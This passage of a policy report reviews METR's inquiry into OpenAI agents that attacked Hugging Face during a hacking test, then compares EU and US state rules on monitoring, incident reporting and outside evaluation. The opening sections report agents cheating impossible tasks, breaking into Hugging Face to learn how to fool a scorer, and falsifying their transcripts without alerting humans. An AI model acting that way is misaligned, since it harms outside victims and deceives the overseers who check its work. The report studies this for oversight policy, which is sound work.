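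OpenAI then invited the team back for a third visit and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and believes it found the responsible agent for another six. It estimates that its final set of about 1,300 transcripts contained slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

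The additional records changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The inquiry would have missed this if it had stopped after the original two days. METR found clear evidence of the falsification in at least 96 transcripts, all from small tests.

METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but it could not search the company's systems itself and had to ask for each dataset. It also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from running the experiments recommended in METR's framework.

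As usual, METR took no payment from the company but accepted free use of its models. METR values that use at about $400,000. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so an investigator without a large budget could not have done the same work unless someone else paid for the model use.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR replaced some of the others with labeled paraphrases. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

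METR also discloses that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this worry affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Why did the agents do it?

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test, but METR came to a different conclusion.

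ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its problems cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents unknowingly given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found each other on the message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal answers.

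The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by the wrong method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

If the agents had been trying to get the answers, OpenAI might have prevented a repeat by storing them more securely. METR's account suggests that OpenAI also needs to find and remove impossible tasks, and to keep its records where agents can't alter them.

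Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. But it found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, and they falsified records to deceive the scorer they imagined. The evidence suggests that agents knowingly broke rules in pursuit of a narrow goal, and gives little support to the idea that they were plotting against OpenAI. However, it comes mostly from their chains of thought, which may leave out some of their reasons.

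### What the inquiry could not determine

The AI agents that searched the transcripts for METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents in the attack. METR caught several errors in their work. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless label but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. A model from another company could have given a useful second reading, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records.

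METR also never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The agents may have been close to submitting their answers, but because they stopped first, nobody knows whether their methods of cheating would have worked. METR could not rule out that some agents had altered records without leaving a trace.

The largest gaps came from the agreed scope. OpenAI chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier message boards during training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The inquiry did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned repairs. METR therefore learned much about what the agents did and the reasons they gave,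 but hardly anything about how they had come to behave that way.

OpenAI's decisions before the attack also remain largely unexamined. Staff let an ExploitGym run continue after the alert on 27 June, and the company restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that its internal service had been compromised. The public has only OpenAI's account of both decisions, and the company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the agents received.

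### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate incidents involving its models. In late November, METR's list of publications contained no report on that investigation. The latest entry on the list was dated 5 November.

The silence doesn't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong. Even METR's narrow inquiry into a single event took four weeks from its agreement with OpenAI to a published report. But outsiders can't tell whether the investigators are still working, have found nothing of interest, or are negotiating over what they may publish. A company and its investigators could avoid this uncertainty by announcing the scope and expected publication date at the start, and by announcing any delay.

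### Telling the people affected

An investigation can't begin until somebody knows about the incident. News of an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took months to reach the people who needed to know. The access happened in June 2026 and was discovered in August. The government was notified in September, and a parliamentary hearing took place in October.

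Better monitoring might have shortened the delay between June and August, which was a problem of detection, but it could not have shortened the delay between August and September, which came after the discovery. The months alone don't show whether that second delay lasted a day or almost two months. Until the government received the notice, it could not respond to it, for example by checking its own records or considering whether to warn patients.

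In the Hugging Face incident, almost all of the delay was in detection. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. Hugging Face had also noticed the attack by itself, which an organisation with a weaker security team might not have done.

A company that discovers an incident can reasonably wait to publish a report until it fully understands the incident. It should notify the victim sooner, because the victim may hold much of the evidence and may still be exposed. The first notice could state only what happened, when, and which accounts or systems to check, and the company could send corrections later.

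A parliamentary hearing can make executives answer questions in public, but politicians can't use it to reconstruct the actions of thousands of agents. Someone has to do that technical work first. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident on 30 September, five weeks after METR published its report.

### By invitation or by right?

METR and Redwood investigated because OpenAI asked them to. In many countries, investigations of transport accidents don't depend on a request from the company. In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline wants it to. It can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over records. It doesn't regulate airlines or decide who is legally liable, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the company. It cannot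 force anyone to adopt its recommendations.

The main advantages of inviting outside evaluators are speed and expertise. METR's team started work while OpenAI's investigation was still under way, and already knew how to read agents' transcripts. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the US government currently lacks the staff for this work. He also thinks that safety researchers would talk more freely to evaluators they know, and that employees would stop posting in a company's internal chat channel if government officials joined it.

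A public board would probably be slower. The NTSB often takes a year or more to publish its final report on a major accident, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model involved. But the NTSB publishes preliminary facts much sooner, much as METR recommends for AI. Some findings, such as why staff did not act on an alarm, would also stay useful after the model was replaced.

At OpenAI, a board with the NTSB's powers could have chosen its own dates and questions, interviewed the people who let the June test continue, and published its findings without OpenAI being able to redact them. It could also have required OpenAI to preserve the research model and let investigators run it under strict security. Employees would have had a legal duty to answer, which matters at a company that later dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report. But legal powers would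 not have restored missing records or made 1,300 very long transcripts easier to read.

Forcing witnesses to answer questions can also make them more guarded, since they may fear their answers will be used in court. American law partly deals with this by barring the use of the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. An AI board would need a similar rule, and strong protection for trade secrets and for details that could help criminals repeat an attack.

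As a compromise, Leicht proposes that the government back independent evaluators and secure their access to companies, both for investigating incidents and for continuous oversight. He would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. Until a law passes, he suggests, a senior official could call a company's chief executive and ask them to let the evaluators in. He expects companies to comply because they want good relations with the White House, but admits that governing this way is objectionable.

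He also recognises that evaluators who know a company well may become too friendly with it. He argues that a government mandate would let them be tougher, because they would no longer depend on the company's goodwill. This is plausible, and METR's account of the pressures on its report supports it. But evaluators could instead come to depend on the officials who send them, and a telephone call gives them no legal right to a document the company refuses to hand over.

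An investigative board with legal power can also draw on outside expertise. The NTSB relies on technical staff from manufacturers and airlines, who take part in its investigations under its direction. An AI board could bring in METR or Redwood in the same way while keeping control of the questions, the evidence and the final report. There are far too many incidents for one board to investigate, so companies could still invite evaluators to look into most of them. The board could take over when an agent has caused serious harm outside the company, as at Hugging Face, because the victims never agreed to let the developer decide what investigators may ask.

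## What do laws and voluntary agreements require after release?

As of December 2026, two major AI laws, the European Union's AI Act (adopted in 2024) and California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025), impose duties on developers after release. Both concentrate on the most powerful models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

The AI Act has separate rules for products and models. Its "high-risk" rules cover AI products used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, lending and handling emergency calls, as well as AI in regulated products such as lifts. Its "general-purpose" rules cover models that can support many different products. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

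The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counts Illinois as the third state to adopt the same core template (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three states define a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

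| Rule | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that sell such systems and organisations that use them | Starts on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers | In force since August 2025; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
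| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Starts on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Starts on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
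| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Voluntary, since September 2026 | None |

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Omnibus, which entered into force that July.

The EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while New York or Illinois could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation. All three states also require smaller frontier developers to report serious incidents, but they can fine only large developers for failing to do so.

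No fine under any of these rules appears to be public so far. The lack of fines is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the Commission has had its powers for only a few months, and in California only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

### Monitoring

Article 72 of the AI Act contains the most detailed monitoring duty. A company that sells a high-risk system will need a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life. Some of that data will have to come from customers, who must watch how the system works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell the seller about risks they notice. But a system already on the market when the rules start will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly.

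Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that they do.

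Developers that signed the safety chapter have agreed to monitor their models after release and to consider suggested methods such as collecting users' feedback, offering bug bounties and watching public forums for signs of misuse. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, when they have reason to think the report's safety argument no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must generally update the report at least every six months.

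The American states require much less monitoring. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company could comply without measuring how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice or encourages a delusion.

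All three states do cover use inside the company, which METR has long argued can be dangerous before any public release. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing, but in New York the state must agree to the change. Officials will learn something about unreleased models from these confidential summaries, but the developer decides how thorough the assessments are.

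### Reporting incidents

The table compares the deadlines for a first report.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | The national authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk (Article 55) | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
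| Code of Practice | The same | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious security breach, such as theft of the model; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | 72 hours |

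In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The EU and the states have very different ideas of what a company should report. In the EU, a serious incident includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An AI system that illegally rejected job applicants because of their race would qualify. The three states require reports only of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

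- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as defined above, causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

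Even the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 may not have met this definition. No deaths or injuries are known, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. METR found that agents had falsified their records. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an imaginary scorer rather than OpenAI's real monitoring, or that the deception did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

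The starting point for each deadline matters as much as its length. California's 15 days begin when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, and a company might claim it has discovered nothing until it finishes investigating. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* names both a formal determination and a reasonable belief as starting points, but doesn't make clear which applies if they come at different times. The wording of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the hardest to evade, because its 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

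The states will publish anonymous summaries of the incidents they have reviewed. California's are due every year from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. Because the definition of an incident is narrow, a summary with no incidents would show very little about ordinary harm.

### A death three months after release

Suppose an American developer that has signed the Code of Practice releases a large model on 1 September 2026. A firm in Lyon uses it to build a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency. On 1 December, an ambulance service finds that the system marked a heart attack as minor and that the patient died waiting. The service tells the firm that day. The firm traces the error to the underlying model and tells the developer on 5 December.

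| Who tells whom | Deadline | Is this a legal duty in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The ambulance service tells the firm, then the French authority | Immediately | No, the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| The firm tells the French authority | 11 December, if the high-risk rules applied | No, for the same reason |
| The firm tells the developer | None in the AI Act | Only if their contract or another law requires it |
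| The developer tells the AI Office | Without undue delay; by 15 December under the Code | Yes, under Article 55 |
| The developer tells California | None | No, the death doesn't fit the state's definition |

The only company with a clear duty under the AI Act is therefore the one furthest from the patient. It learned of the death only after four days, and would never have learned of it if the firm had stayed silent or blamed its own software. Other laws may fill part of this gap. For example, if the system also counted as a medical device, EU device law would have required the firm to report the death within ten days.

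Under the Code, the developer would then have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the matter was resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. If the high-risk rules applied, the developer would also have to investigate. It would have to tell the authority before altering the system in a way that might hide the cause. This precaution is sensible because an engineer's first instinct may be to fix the fault, which could destroy the evidence.

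If the death had happened in Los Angeles, SB 53 would not have required the developer to report it, because only one person died, nobody stole the model, and a wrong ranking isn't a loss of control in any ordinary sense. The developer would also have no duty to report such a death in New York or Illinois after their laws take effect.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its operator's control and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. The developer gets clear evidence of this on 2 January 2027. It would have to report to New York and Illinois by 5 January and to California by 17 January. If more patients were in danger, it would also have to alert an appropriate authority by 3 January. None of the three states' laws would require it to tell the patient's family or other hospitals that use the same agent.

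### Access for outside evaluators

The Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to it, including its source code. It can use this power to investigate systemic risks, or when a company has not supplied enough information to judge whether it is complying. No American state gives its officials an equivalent right to test a model.

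Under the Code, developers also agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, to those models' chains of thought, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and generally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. These promises are close to the safe harbour that outside researchers have asked for. But developers choose which evaluators to admit, and they don't have to provide this access for a model they can show is as safe as one already assessed.

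California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to disclose the extent to which evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A company could apparently satisfy the disclosure rule by stating that no outside evaluators took part.

Illinois goes further by requiring every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't define a financial interest, so it isn't clear whether it would exclude a consulting firm such as Accenture, which sells products built on Anthropic's models.

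In these compliance audits, the auditor has to assess the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially followed the law, which includes following its own safety framework. If the framework promises a test for dangerous biological knowledge after every major update, the auditor should find out whether the company ran those tests. The auditor doesn't have to repeat them or judge whether the model is safe. This explains an apparent conflict with NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, which reports that no law requires outside evaluation.

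The company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are also entitled to see only a redacted version, which could make it hard for them to check whether a trade-secret claim was justified.

California has passed two laws that regulate AI evaluators but don't require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026, and neither is likely to have any practical effect before 2027. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The final text of the other law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations".

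To set these criteria, the agency must consider whether an auditor can assess the risks of systems "in operation", which is relevant to evaluation after release. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their work. SB 813 explicitly doesn't require developers to hire one of these auditors. But if someone sues a developer for harm, the court can consider that the developer had passed such an audit, though this would not settle the case. This may give developers a reason to pay for an audit.

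There may not be enough evaluators for all this work. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for laws of this kind, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got only four working days. The AEF-1 standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 working days are often necessary. None of the state laws sets a minimum time for testing a model.

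### Acting on the findings

A company that finds its high-risk system breaks the AI Act's rules will have to correct it immediately, or withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. National authorities will be able to order this if the company doesn't act. The Commission can already require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer for refusing.

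These laws don't let officials in California, New York and Illinois take a model off the market for being dangerous. They can only seek a fine if a large developer breaks a specific rule, for example by hiding an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, or failing to follow its own framework. An Illinois auditor can recommend improvements, but the law doesn't require the company to adopt them.

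Employees may be the first to know that a company has ignored a warning. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not list outside evaluators among the protected recipients, so an engineer who took the same concern to METR would have to rely on another law or on the company's permission. This gap matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers.

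Congress has not passed a comparable national law, and proposals such as the FRONTIER Act have no legal force unless they pass. In case one does, each state lets a developer meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required independent audits. These conditions might no longer apply if Congress overrode state AI laws altogether.

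### What companies promise voluntarily

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. NPR reports that the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions and values. The companies also promised to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices.

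These promises go beyond the three states' monitoring requirements, because a system can depart from its users' intentions without risking a catastrophe. A company that breaks them faces no legal penalty, though it could break state law if it also misled the public about catastrophic risk. Embarrassment may also influence companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House.

Companies make more detailed promises in their safety frameworks, which several published before any law required them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

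Several of the weaknesses they found concern what happens after release:

- Most companies scored close to zero for promising to look for risks that nobody had identified yet. Their frameworks concentrated on known dangers such as biological weapons and hacking.
- Many promises depended on phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for major decisions such as pausing development. It often wasn't clear who had the final say.
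- Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check that the company was still doing what it had promised.
- Some companies had weakened their promises when they revised their frameworks, without clearly explaining why.

Some companies also judged their risks relative to their competitors'. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. But if several companies had such a clause, each could cite the others as a reason to lower its standards.

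The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. AI risk management is young, and they compared it with industries that have had decades of practice. They also scored companies on their documents, so a company that monitors its models carefully but writes little about it would score badly. Still, companies could do much better by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best existing promise on each criterion would score 54%.

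These frameworks matter more under SB 53, because a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own. That should make companies take their promises more seriously, but it may also make them promise less. A promise to "retest every deployed model each quarter" is much easier to breach than a promise to "retest models as appropriate." The law limits this by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects, including the use of outside evaluators and the response to incidents. A company that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But California doesn't set a minimum standard for most of what a framework promises, and Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

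### The comparison with medicines and medical devices

For decades, regulators have monitored medicines and medical devices after approval. In the United States, a drug company has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a serious side effect that the drug's label doesn't mention, whether or not the company thinks the drug caused it. The maker of a medical device generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused. Hospitals must also report deaths linked to devices. The FDA can require companies to run new studies after approval, withdraw a drug's approval, and order the recall of a dangerous device.

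Vioxx shows why reports alone are not enough. Merck began selling this arthritis painkiller in the United States in 1999. It withdrew the drug in 2004, after a trial found that people who had taken it for more than 18 months had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as people who had taken a placebo. Many older patients have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. The trial revealed the danger because it had a comparison group, though Merck was running it to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA broader powers to require safety studies of drugs already on sale.

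Loneliness, delusions and bad financial decisions were common before chatbots, so even thousands of reports may not show whether chatbots make them more common. A regulator with the FDA's powers could order a trial that varied how long people used a chatbot. OpenAI's study with MIT did not vary this. None of the AI laws described here clearly gives a regulator the power to order such a trial.

Compulsory reporting by hospitals is also worth copying. In the Lyon example, the developer depended on the firm to tell it about the death. A rule requiring organisations to report serious harm directly to both the developer and a regulator would solve this problem, at least for professional users. Members of the public who use a chatbot at home have no organisation to report for them.

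The comparison works less well because AI models change so often. A pill sold today has the same active ingredient as one sold five years ago, so researchers can combine evidence from all those years. For medical devices that keep changing, the FDA has a partial solution. It can approve a plan in which the maker of an AI-based device describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The maker can then make those changes without applying again. This works better for a tool that reads X-rays than for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know what the next version will be able to do.

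Regulators also approve drugs for specific uses, weighing the benefits and harms of each use. Doctors can prescribe a drug for other uses, but they remain responsible for the choice. People use the same chatbot for homework, programming and advice about chest pain, usually with no professional involved. Withdrawing it because of dangerous medical advice would also take it away from the programmers. Restricting one use would often be better, and the EU's high-risk rules are partly based on this idea. But such rules can largely fail to cover a general chatbot that nobody sells as a medical product, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

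The power to withdraw a product is weakest for models that anyone can download. When a drug company recalls a medicine, pharmacies stop selling it and patients eventually run out. A regulator could order the developer and large hosting companies to stop offering a model, which would cut off many ordinary users but not people who had already saved a copy. A regulator would therefore have to do much more of its work on these models before release.
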